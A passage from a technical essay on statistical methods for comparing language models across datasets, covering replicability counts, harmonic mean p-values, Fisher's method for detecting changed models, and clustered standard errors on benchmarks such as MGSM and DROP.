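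Holm's method is still used. *CARE* (2026), a study of a model that drafts replies for mental-health counselors, applied the method to the model's comparisons with three baselines, separately for each metric.

### Simulations with no real differences

Dror and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons over 100 independent datasets, with no real difference on any of them. They report that the simple count overstated the true number, zero, in 96.3% of runs, the Fisher count in 2.1% and the Bonferroni count in 0.1%. For independent, uniform p-values, the exact probabilities are higher, at 99.4%, 5% and 4.9%. The published percentages match the chance of claiming a difference on two or more datasets, so they probably leave out the runs that claimed a difference on exactly one. The exact probabilities for the two proposed counts, Fisher and Bonferroni, are still within their 5% limit.

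In a second simulation, 34 of the 100 tests were independent and the rest formed two groups of 33, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 within the groups. The simple count was too high in 94.3% of runs, the Fisher count in 23.4% and the Bonferroni count in 4.6%. The Fisher count's error rate was almost five times its stated limit, even though a third of the tests were independent.

### Why the Fisher count can exceed the simple count

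The paper's clearest real example compares two parsers, Mate and Redshift, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate scored 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points higher on all seven datasets, which cover different kinds of English text, such as news broadcasts, magazines and telephone conversations. The p-values, from smallest to largest, were 0.0046, 0.0376, 0.0823, 0.0912, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. Two are below 0.05, so the simple count is 2. The table gives the partial conjunction p-values.

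| Claim: Mate is better on | Fisher | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 dataset | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| at least 2 | 0.004 | 0.23 |
| at least 3 | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| at least 4 | 0.024 | 0.36 |
| at least 5 | 0.045 | 0.29 |
| at least 6 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| all 7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The Bonferroni count is 1 and the Fisher count is 5. For the claim about five datasets, Fisher's method sets aside the four smallest p-values and combines the other three, 0.0969, 0.0979 and 0.1662. None is significant alone, but three independent results that all favor Mate this much are unlikely if Mate has no advantage on any of those datasets. The combined result doesn't show which datasets have an effect, and Holm's procedure identifies only magazines. Shenhav and colleagues describe a similar medical case, a review of 11 trials of a breast cancer treatment. Only three trials were significant, but the lower bound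 on the number in which the treatment had an effect was six.

The count of 5 is valid if the tests are independent, but a correlation of only 0.1 between them would reduce it to 4, because Brown's correction from section 2 would raise the p-value for five datasets from 0.045 to 0.054. At a threshold of 0.01, Dror and colleagues find counts of 1, 0 and 2 for the simple, Bonferroni and Fisher methods. The methods agree when Mate's lead is larger. It led a third parser, SpaCy, by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and all three methods give a count of 7 out of 7.

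### Counts that mix up the direction

The formulas require one-sided p-values for the claim that A is better, but some of the paper's data don't meet this condition. One example compares two methods, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, on part-of-speech tagging (labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on) in 23 languages. The published counts of languages where MIMICK is better are 11 by simple counting, 6 by Bonferroni and 16 by Fisher. But MIMICK scored higher in only 13 of the 23 languages, and seven of the 11 significant differences favor CHAR→TAG.

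Holm's procedure carries the error into the list of named languages, which includes Tamil, Basque and Indonesian as wins for MIMICK. The original results in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017), by Yuval Pinter, Robert Guthrie and Jacob Eisenstein, put MIMICK behind CHAR→TAG in all three. In Tamil, MIMICK scored 81.6% and CHAR→TAG scored 85.0%. The p-values for these languages are tiny because CHAR→TAG scored clearly higher. For the claim that MIMICK is better, they should be close to 1. The replicability analysis makes the same error when comparing two sets of word representations, where it lists one dataset, YP-130, as a win for word2vec although GloVe scored higher on it.

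*Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* (2019) proposes a better way to report such data, which is to give a separate lower bound for each direction, each at half the usual error rate. Applied to the tagging results with the Bonferroni formula, this gives at least three languages where MIMICK is better (Hungarian, Chinese and Czech) and at least three where CHAR→TAG is better (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The evidence supports the claim that each method is better on some languages, but not an overall win for MIMICK on 16 languages.

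Even a correct "at least u" claim allows for exceptions. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, point out that if three effects out of four are positive, the fourth can still be negative. Researchers who haven't chosen a direction in advance usually test both directions and double the smaller p-value. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss prove that with independent, normally distributed estimates, the Bonferroni version needs no doubling when u is greater than (N + 1)/2, since two opposite effects cannot both hold in a majority of the datasets.

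### Twelve sentiment tests on four sets of reviews

Dror and colleagues also reanalyzed a study of sentiment classification, in which a program learns from reviews of one kind of product and then judges whether reviews of another kind are positive or negative. Books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances give 12 combinations, called setups. There are only four test sets, each with 2,000 reviews, so every setup shares its test reviews with two others. The study compared a newer method, AE-SCL-SR, with an established one, MSDA.

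The published counts are 10 by simple counting, 6 by Bonferroni and 10 by Fisher. Dror and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni count, because the shared reviews rule out Fisher's method. Their Fisher count also appears to be wrong. The p-values in the paper's table give 0.185 for "at least 10" and 0.033 for "at least 9", so the count should be 9.

The gap between 10 and 6 arises because the paper uses two-sided p-values for a one-sided claim, not for the reason it gives. In the setup that goes from electronics to kitchen appliances, AE-SCL-SR was ahead by one review in 2,000, and the p-value was 0.95. For a lead that small, a one-sided test would give a p-value just under 0.5, so the printed values must be two-sided. AE-SCL-SR leads in all ten significant setups, and halving their p-values to match the one-sided claim raises the Bonferroni count from 6 to 10. Allowing for dependence then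 does not reduce the count at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.01, it reduces the count from nine by simple counting to five by Bonferroni.

### Which benchmarks count as independent now

Dror and colleagues treat two datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. This working definition is easy to apply to current evaluations, and many of them use datasets that do not meet it.

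Asking the same questions under several prompts, as with the twenty templates in section 2, does not count as replication because the samples are the same. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, under three prompt and scoring settings, and applies a Bonferroni correction within each. Winning in all three would show that a model's lead holds across those settings, but not that it holds on new questions.

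Dependence between tests doesn't always produce many significant results. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) told models to answer as different kinds of people and compared their accuracy on the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects. Of 720 tests, five were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. If the p-values were uniform, about 36 would fall below 0.05 by chance. The shortfall suggests that the tests were conservative, as section 2 showed for right-or-wrong scores with few disagreements. With so few significant results, a partial conjunction count would probably be low, and Fisher's version couldn't be used anyway because the tests share questions.

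Translated benchmarks meet only the first half of the definition. A question in Spanish and the same question in Japanese have no text in common, but one is a transformation of the other. According to *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), the benchmark MMLU-ProX has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. The 1,600 items in the evaluation in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) are the same 400 questions in four languages.

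A single benchmark can contain both kinds of dataset. One part of *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 960 questions, 160 specific to each of six languages, and presents all 960 in all six languages. The six sets of 160 meet the definition, but the six language versions of the full 960 do not. Benchmarks that native speakers' institutions wrote separately come closer to what Dror and colleagues had in mind. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) uses several, including 224 Estonian and 534 Lithuanian exam questions from the INCLUDE collection.

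The distinction affects how to interpret counts of languages. Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of answering questions by way of English in *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*. They count the languages in which their method scores higher and apply a sign test, which gives the chance of at least that many wins if each method were equally likely to win in each language. On MGSM, a set of math problems in 11 languages, their method with Llama won in every language that wasn't a tie. Eleven independent wins would have a one-sided p-value of 0.0005. If the translations were so close that every language had to give the same result, the 11 wins would count as only one, with a p-value of 0.5. The correct p-value lies between these two and depends on the item-level correlations.

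The definition covers only the test data, not the shared graders and training runs described in section 2. Mate and Redshift were each trained on one collection of texts, so even though no sentence appears in two of the seven genres, the genres would not provide independent evidence for a claim about the parsing methods in general.

### What Bonferroni gives up

The usual objection to Bonferroni, which Dror and colleagues accept, is that it loses power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose A beats B with p = 0.02 on each of 20 datasets. The Fisher count is 20 if the datasets are independent, but the Bonferroni count is zero because the first step multiplies 0.02 by 20, giving 0.4.

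Part of this loss comes from starting at "at least one" and working up. A researcher who commits in advance to the claim that A is better on all 20 datasets needs only the largest p-value to be 0.05 or less. That test is valid under any dependence, and it succeeds here, but a single dataset with a p-value above 0.05 would make it fail. *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension* (2012) makes a related criticism in genetics, where relying on the larger of two p-values wastes the evidence from a very strong first study.

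Researchers can also recover power by assuming something about the dependence between tests. Simes's method multiplies the smallest p-value by N, the second smallest by N/2, the third by N/3 and so on, and keeps the lowest result. It is valid for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence, and Dror and colleagues mention it as an alternative. On the sentiment p-values as printed, it gives a count of 8, while Bonferroni gives 6. Positive dependence is plausible there, because reviews that suit AE-SCL-SR in one setup will probably suit it in the others that use them. Researchers who have the item-level results can avoid this assumption by resampling whole reviews, as section 2 described.

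A small count may also result from low power. *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews* warns against treating a failed test of replication as evidence that an effect does not replicate. The Bonferroni count of 1 for Mate and Redshift is a lower bound, so Mate could still be better on all seven datasets.

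## Two recent tools that combine p-values for language models

Two tools from 2025 do this kind of pooling automatically. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from IBM Research that compares language models over several datasets and shows which pairs differ significantly. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a company has altered the model behind an online service. Both tools combine p-values into a test of the global null, but the two papers draw very different conclusions from it.

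### Fifteen models and four programming languages

Ackerman and colleagues demonstrate their framework on CrossCodeEval, a benchmark that tests how well models fill in missing code. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of code models, the items come from open-source repositories (collections of files that make up a software project) in C#, Java, Python and TypeScript. Each item requires information from another file in the same repository. *CrossCodeEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, found that models do significantly better when they are given that information.

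The scores come from an earlier evaluation of 15 openly available models. Three metrics compare each completion with the real code. Edit similarity measures how closely the text matches. Identifier precision is the share of the model's variable and function names that are right, and identifier recall is the share of the right names that the model produced.

Within each language, the framework puts the three metrics on a common scale and averages them for every item, giving each model one score per item. It then runs a paired t-test on each of the 105 pairs of the fifteen models in each of the four languages, for a total of 420 tests. Because the items differ between languages, scores can't be paired by item across languages, so the framework combines each model pair's four two-sided p-values into a harmonic mean p-value, with an adjustment for the 420 tests.

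Averaging the metrics before testing is a sound choice. Testing each metric separately would have given each pair 12 p-values, and the three from each language would have been strongly dependent because the metrics score the same completions.

Once the p-values are combined, all 105 pairs of models differ significantly. The framework draws a chart in which a model's height shows its average score, and a line joins any two models whose difference is not significant. The pooled chart for CrossCodeEval therefore has no lines and looks like a complete ranking from 1 to 15.

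### How the harmonic mean p-value works

Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed the method for genetics, where a study may run millions of correlated tests. With equal weights, the harmonic mean of k p-values is

h = k / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ).

Under the null hypothesis, a p-value is below x with probability x, so 1/p exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t. This distribution has a heavy tail, so when the average of k such terms is very large, it is usually because one term is enormous. For the harmonic mean to be as small as h, the average must reach 1/h, which requires a term of about k/h. Each of the k terms has probability h/k of being that large, so the total probability is about h. A small harmonic mean is therefore approximately its own p-value. Correlation between the p-values changes this result little as long as two of them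 are rarely extremely small together.

In the invented evaluation of section 1, the four p-values were 0.0002, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.37. Their harmonic mean is 0.0008, but it rises to 0.52 without the arithmetic subtask. Ackerman and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean to the methods in SciPy partly because it "better reflects the average of the p-values", but the ordinary average of these four is 0.42. Their stronger reason is that a single p-value of 1 makes Stouffer's combined p-value 1, whereas it adds only 1 to the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean.

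### The dispute over its error rate

The approximation is less accurate at ordinary thresholds. To keep the error rate at 5%, Wilson's table lowers the threshold for the harmonic mean from 0.05 to 0.040 for 10 p-values, 0.034 for 1,000, and 0.023 for a billion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, proved that the unadjusted harmonic mean rejects too often at every threshold, even when the tests are independent. For equal weights, their proof compares it with Simes's method from section 3, which is exact for independent tests and never gives a smaller p-value. They also proved that no fixed multiplier works for every number of tests, because the necessary adjustment grows with the logarithm of that number. They recommend Simes's method or the Cauchy combination instead.

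A second objection concerns dependence. Wilson's original paper called the method robust to positive dependence and said that its assumption of independence "can be relaxed". In a published letter, Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols described a form of dependence, with a parameter of 0.2, under which even the adjusted test had an error rate of 9% at a 5% threshold. In *Trade-offs in Model Averaging Using Multilevel Tests*, Wilson (2019) accepted the figure but denied that it showed an error, conceding only that the original paper should have qualified its statement more. Wilson's condition for robustness is that, when one p-value is below x, the chance that another is also below x must shrink to zero as x does. This guarantees the right error rate at very small thresholds, but not necessarily at 0.05. In Wilson's simulations, Simes's method and Bonferroni both controlled the error rate under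 the same dependence.

Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, questioned how useful the robustness is. They proved that for imperfectly correlated normal test statistics, methods of this type are valid as the threshold approaches zero but also become equivalent to Bonferroni in that limit. However, the methods had a clear advantage in simulations where test statistics tended to be extreme together.

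A version that is valid under any dependence multiplies the harmonic mean by e × ln k, a factor that appears in *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026). For four p-values, the factor is 3.8. If all four equal p, the result is 3.8p, slightly below Bonferroni's 4p. If one is much smaller than the rest, the result is about 15 times that p-value, compared with 4 times under Bonferroni.

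Wilson also made two mistakes that affect tests of many groups of p-values, which the IBM framework runs on its 105 pairs. In a correction, Wilson (2019) explained that the threshold for a group must depend on the total number of tests, not the number in the group, and that the original paper applied two steps of the adjustment in the wrong order. Versions of Wilson's software before 3.0 contained one or both errors. The errors did not affect a single test of all the p-values together.

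### Why the dispute matters little for CrossCodeEval

Wilson's corrected rule sets a threshold of about 0.035 for 420 tests. Each pair of models has 1/105 of the total weight, so a pair passes only if the harmonic mean of its four p-values is at most 0.035/105, or about 0.0003. The smallest of four p-values can't be larger than their harmonic mean, so every pair that passed must have a p-value of about 0.0003 or less in at least one language.

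Multiplying that p-value by four gives a Bonferroni p-value of about 0.001 for the pair, which is valid under any dependence between the languages. The claim that all 105 pairs differ needs no further correction, for the same reason as the claim about all 20 datasets in section 3. So the result would still hold if Bonferroni, which nobody disputes, replaced the harmonic mean, provided the 420 original p-values are valid.

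### What "all pairs differ" establishes

The combined test addresses the global null, so a significant result shows only that the two models in a pair differ in at least one language. It doesn't show which model is better, because the p-values are two-sided and a lead for either model counts. Ackerman and colleagues write that when the highest models on a chart have no lines to the others, this is "a clear indicator that these systems are significantly the best". That inference is reasonable for one dataset, where a significant difference favors the model with the higher average, but it doesn't follow for a chart that pools four languages.

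The six best models show why this matters. The framework's score standardizes the results before averaging them, and the simple average does not.

| Model | Simple average | Framework's score |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.5926 | 0.1345 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.5783 | 0.1086 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.5768 | 0.0868 |
| Stable Code 3B | 0.5705 | 0.0744 |
| Granite 34B | 0.5749 | 0.0521 |
| Granite 20B | 0.5714 | 0.0418 |

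Stable Code ranks fourth on the framework's score but sixth on the simple average, behind both Granite models. It differs significantly from each Granite model in the tests, but which model is better depends on the method of averaging.

Some of these differences are also tiny. On the simple average, Granite 20B leads Stable Code by 0.0009, or 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose each language has 2,500 items and the item-by-item difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error in one language is then 0.6 points, and a p-value of 0.0003 requires a lead of about 2.2 points. If Granite 20B had that lead in one language, it would have to trail by an average of 0.6 points in the other three to finish only 0.09 ahead. This example is hypothetical, and the framework tests standardized scores, but when a significant difference nearly disappears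 in the average, each model probably leads in at least one language.

The framework also computes an effect size alongside each p-value, which would help here. For paired data, this is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Effect sizes have a sign, so opposite leads cancel when the framework averages them across languages, giving more weight to languages with less variable data. Users can also have the framework join all models whose difference falls short of a "medium" or "large" effect, conventionally 0.5 or 0.8. In the example above, the 2.2-point lead has an effect size of only 0.07. Ackerman and colleagues warn that significant p-values often come with unimpressive effect sizes, but they report no pooled effect sizes for CrossCodeEval. A chart based on those might have had many lines joining models.

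### Several completions from one repository

The harmonic mean p-value can be used when the p-values are somewhat dependent, but each one must be valid. A paired t-test gives a valid p-value only if the items are independent. Ackerman and colleagues treat every completion as a separate observation and describe no adjustment for items from the same repository.

Such items may share naming conventions, libraries and supporting files, so a model whose training data included similar code could gain on all of them. If the score differences of items from the same repository have a correlation of 0.1, then by the variance formula from section 2, the variance of the average would be 1.9 times what the t-test assumes with ten items per repository, and 3.9 times with thirty.

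A p-value at the threshold of 0.0003 corresponds to a difference of 3.6 standard errors. To remain significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for four languages, a difference must be at least 2.5 standard errors. The variance could therefore grow by a factor of (3.6/2.5)², or about 2, before any of the 105 differences might lose significance. Running the tests on repository averages, or resampling whole repositories, would show whether the differences remain significant.

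### Detecting a changed model from its writing

Companies that offer language models online sometimes update them without notice, which can break software that depends on them. To detect such updates, Dima and colleagues propose collecting thousands of short texts from the service at two times, using the same prompts, and comparing the texts' features. These include word count, reading ease, emotional tone and how well a smaller model can predict the text (its perplexity). They tested the method mainly on five older OpenAI models, with 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each.

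For each feature, Dima and colleagues run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the old texts and 45% of the new ones have fewer than 150 words, the gap at that point is 0.05. They misread the resulting p-value as the probability that both samples came from the same model.

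They use Fisher's method to combine the p-values for three features into one decision: word count, a sentiment score and a measure of vocabulary diversity. They call these features "arguably independent" but report no correlations or other check. In their background section, they note that measures of vocabulary diversity are sensitive to text length, which is a reason to doubt that the features are independent. All three p-values also come from the same texts, so a sample that happened to contain unusually long ones could shift several features together.

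These three features were the best at detecting a change of the 11 individual features in the main comparison. If Dima and colleagues chose them after seeing that, the results overstate how well the combination would work on a new pair of models.

### False alarms

Dima and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for the Fisher combination. At a 5% threshold, the rate should be 5% if the features are independent. If all three features always gave the same p-value, Fisher's method would raise an alarm whenever that value was below 0.123, so the rate would be 12%. A developer who checked a service once a day would then get about 45 false alarms a year instead of 18.

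They do test individual features on pairs of samples from the same model. For perplexity, they split each of the five models' texts in half and find p-values between 0.23 and 0.90, so there are no false alarms. Five successes are weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a test with a rate of 45% would still have a 5% chance of passing all five. They also compare 11 features on same-model samples, for a total of 55 tests, and conclude that the method avoids false alarms. None of these tests measures the false alarm rate when Fisher's method combines three features.

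The main experiment mixes texts from two successive OpenAI models and compares collections in which the newer model's share differs by 1% to 10%. Fisher's method detected none of the 1% and 2% differences, which might suggest that it almost never raises a false alarm.

The published statistics suggest another explanation, which is that the collections share most of their texts. For perplexity, the gap between the two models' full sets of texts was 0.365, so collections that differ by 1%, 4% and 5% should have gaps of about 0.004, 0.015 and 0.018, plus or minus random variation. The published gaps are 0.003 and 0.004 for the 1% differences, 0.015 for both 4% differences, and 0.017 and 0.020 for the 5% differences. These show almost no random variation, although two separate samples of 22,000 texts from a single model would typically differ by about 0.008. Dima and colleagues call the collections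 independently generated, but they also describe building each one by replacing a few texts in the one before.

Shared texts remove the chance differences that cause false alarms, so the experiment can't show how often false alarms would occur. It also can't show how often the method would detect a small change in practice, when a developer compares fresh texts each time. The detection rates do allow a rough comparison between methods. Fisher's method detected every 4% difference and none smaller with 11,000 texts, and every 3% difference and none smaller with 22,000. A Bonferroni correction over all the features gave the same results without assuming independence. Word count alone did better than either, detecting 97% of the 3% differences with 11,000 texts and 84% of the 2% differences with 22,000, though a developer wouldn't know in advance which feature to trust.

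### The same null hypothesis, two different claims

Dima and colleagues only need to reject the global null, because they want to know whether a model has changed in any feature, regardless of the direction or size of the difference. In a further experiment, they added a line to a model's instructions describing it as "the brightest and happiest LLM ever", after telling it to ignore what followed. The average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The test correctly flagged a change, even though it was the opposite of what the line described. Rejecting the global null is not enough for a ranking of models, because readers want to know which model is better, by how much, and whether the lead holds in every language.

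The two results also rest on different assumptions. For CrossCodeEval, the choice of combination method hardly matters, but the result depends on whether completions from one repository are independent. In *You've Changed*, each text comes from a separate request with a fixed prompt, so the texts are close to independent, and the weak point is dependence between features. Dima and colleagues could measure the effect of this dependence with the texts they already have. They could repeatedly split one model's texts at random into two samples, keeping each text's features together, and apply Fisher's method to each split. The share of splits that raised an alarm would be the missing false alarm rate.

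## Questions that share a passage or are translations of each other

The CrossCodeEval result in section 4 depends on how similar the completions from one repository are. An analyst who has the item-level scores can account for this with a clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences. Miller explained how to use it for language model evaluations in 2024, and much current practice follows that paper. The paper covers two common designs, reading-comprehension evaluations that ask several questions about each passage and multilingual evaluations that ask each question in several languages. In both, the evaluation's builders selected passages or original questions, and each one added a group of items.

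### The formula, term by term

Suppose a model averages s̄ on n questions, and let d be the difference between its score on one question and that average. For large n, the ordinary squared standard error is the sum of d² over all questions, divided by n². This leaves out the products of different questions' deviations, because they average zero when the questions are independent. Two questions about the same passage tend to deviate in the same direction, so their products average more than zero. Miller's formula puts these products back for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

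SE² = ( sum of dᵢ² over all questions + sum of dᵢdⱼ over pairs in the same cluster ) / n².

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. Within a cluster, the squares and cross-products add up to the square of the cluster's total deviation, D, which gives a shorter form:

SE² = ( sum of D² over all clusters ) / n².

The table shows what three passages would contribute to an evaluation on which the model averages 0.75.

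| Scores on the passage's three questions | Squares | Cross-products | Total (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.19 | +0.38 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.69 | −0.63 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.69 | +3.38 | 5.06 |

Passages where the model gets every question right or every question wrong raise the standard error, and mixed passages lower it. If scores within a passage agree no more often than they would by chance, the cross-products roughly cancel over the evaluation, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

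At the other extreme, every question in a cluster has the same score. With G clusters of m questions each, n equals Gm, and each D is m times the deviation of a single question. The factors of m² cancel, leaving the sum of one squared deviation per cluster, divided by G². This is the ordinary formula for G observations, so each cluster counts as one question, however many it contains.

The formula requires only that the clusters be independent of one another; the correlation within clusters can differ from one to the next. It can also give a smaller standard error than the ordinary one. Suppose an evaluation pairs each true-or-false statement with its negation, and a model answers "true" to everything. The model gets exactly one of each pair right, so every D is zero and so is the clustered standard error. Zero is correct here because the model would also score 50% on new pairs.

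### What clustering costs on three evaluations

If all clusters have m questions and any two questions in a cluster have correlation ρ, the formula multiplies the ordinary variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Section 2 applied the same factor to twenty prompt templates. Survey statisticians call it the design effect, and economists call it the Moulton factor. Dividing the number of questions by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would provide the same information.

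Miller measured ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading-comprehension evaluations, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, the multilingual math problems from section 3. Miller counts ten languages in MGSM. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those measurements. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one, and the correlation comes from solving the formula for ρ, using the average cluster size.

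| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score in this sense. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three for RACE-H, and its scores within a passage are much more alike. The correlation of 0.54 is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that every passage has the same number of questions. Passages with more questions count for more in the design effect, so if the typical DROP question belonged to a passage with 25 questions, a correlation of 0.35 would be enough to produce the measured ratio.

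More questions about the same passages would add very little precision. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of G/ρ. For DROP the limit is about 1,090, so any number of further questions about its 588 passages would add the equivalent of at most 60 independent ones. For MGSM the limit is about 890. Translating the 250 problems into another hundred languages would improve precision less than writing 100 new problems and translating each into the existing ten.

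The correlation can be far higher when questions come from a common rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about choosing maintenance actions for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averages 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5 points. The paper also compares top models by averaging each model's score within each rule and treating each rule as one observation. None of the four closest pairs differs significantly on that test.

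A weak correlation also matters when clusters are large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories. The typical correlation within a repository was about 0.04. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random from the whole benchmark, the standard deviation of the score rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as precise a score as 26 random ones.

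### A gap of 2.7 points on MGSM

Miller compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, which score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. Their ordinary standard errors are both about 0.9 points, and their clustered standard errors are 1.6 and 1.5 points respectively. Miller gives a correlation of 0.37 between their scores. An analyst can test the gap in four ways, with or without pairing the models and with or without clustering the problems. The z-scores and p-values below use unrounded standard errors of the difference.

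| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, not clustered | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Paired, not clustered | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.008 |
| Unpaired, clustered | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Paired, clustered | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.12 |

Only the last analysis uses all the structure in the data. Its 95% interval runs from 6.1 points in Dreadnought's favor to 0.7 in Galleon's. An analyst who accounts for pairing but not clustering ends up further from this result than one who accounts for neither.

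Pairing and clustering usually pull in opposite directions because they concern different correlations. Pairing uses the correlation between two models on the same question. The variance of a difference is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B,

and the covariance is normally positive because of the shared difficulty described in section 1. Clustering concerns the correlation between different questions for the same model, or for the same difference between models. Those cross-products enter the variance with a plus sign, so positive ones widen the error.

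Pairing also changes how much clustering matters. A hard passage lowers both models' scores on all its questions. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes that shared effect and leaves any tendency of the passage to suit one model more than the other. The differences may therefore be much less clustered than the scores, and DROP's ratio of 3.05, which describes a single model's score, is a poor guide to the error of a gap between two models. Miller's paired and clustered formula accounts for this by applying the sum of D² to the question-by-question differences.

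A reader who has only the two clustered standard errors can't reproduce that calculation exactly. It also requires the correlation between the models' total scores on each cluster, which may differ from the correlation between their scores on single questions. The table uses a correlation of 0.37 in both paired rows. If the correlation between cluster totals were 0.7, the standard error in the last row would be 1.2 points and the gap would be significant (p = 0.03). This is a good reason for authors to publish the paired standard error itself, as Miller recommends.

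In the other two parts of the fictional comparison, Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the MATH benchmark, with a paired standard error of 0.7, and trails by 3.1 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval, with a standard error of 2.1. Miller observes that a reader who counts wins would prefer Dreadnought, while a careful analyst would tend to prefer Galleon, since only the MATH difference is significant. The analyst's preference goes a little too far, because the tests establish that Galleon is better on MATH, but the HumanEval and MGSM intervals lie mostly on Dreadnought's side.

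Clustering also affects how many questions an evaluation needs. Miller calculates that, under one set of plausible assumptions, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. If the differences between models had MGSM's design effect of 3.5, it would need about 3,400 questions, or 340 problems in each of ten languages.

### Two errors in the Llama 3 intervals

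Meta's Llama 3 technical report was unusual in 2024 for giving confidence intervals on many evaluations. Miller finds that some of these intervals are too wide and others probably too narrow.

The report uses the formula √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) throughout, but it is correct only when every score is 0 or 1. Some evaluations award partial credit, such as an F1 score, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. For scores between 0 and 1, s² is never larger than s, so the variance can't exceed s̄(1 − s̄) and is smaller whenever some answers earn partial credit. In those cases, the formula makes the intervals too wide.

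The intervals for reading comprehension also ignore shared passages, which makes them too narrow. Where an evaluation has both features, the errors partly offset each other, but the error from ignoring clustering can easily be the larger one. In another of Miller's fictional results, Galleon scores 87.1 on DROP with a clustered standard error of 0.8, while the Llama 3 formula would give 0.34. Miller did not recompute the published intervals, which would require the item-level scores, so the size of the error in any particular interval is unknown.

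### Too few clusters

The accuracy of a clustered standard error depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of questions. The formula measures deviations from the evaluation's own average, which lies closer to the clusters in the sample than the true average does. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance. The bias is negligible for MGSM's 250 problems. With four clusters, the variance estimate is on average a quarter too small, and with one cluster it is always zero, because the deviations from an average add up to zero.

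The estimate also varies more from sample to sample when there are few clusters, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. If the clusters are equal in size and their averages follow a normal distribution, a test at the 5% level that uses Miller's formula and 1.96 rejects a true null hypothesis about 19% of the time with four clusters, 10% with ten and 6% with fifty. The rate can be higher in regression analyses. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) reports 29.6% for a cluster-robust test at the 5% level in a simulation with four groups.

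*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb reject any such minimum in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists. They find that 20 clusters can be enough when the clusters are similar, but 200 can be too few when they are not. In one simulation they describe, a single cluster held half the sample, and tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis nearly 50% of the time even with 201 clusters. An evaluation has the same weakness when one repository or document supplies most of its questions.

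Multiplying the estimated variance by G/(G − 1) removes its average bias. Replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 3.18 for four clusters, accounts for the noise in the estimate. MacKinnon and colleagues consider these corrections insufficient when clusters are few or uneven. They recommend also running a wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' errors, and they favor a jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn.

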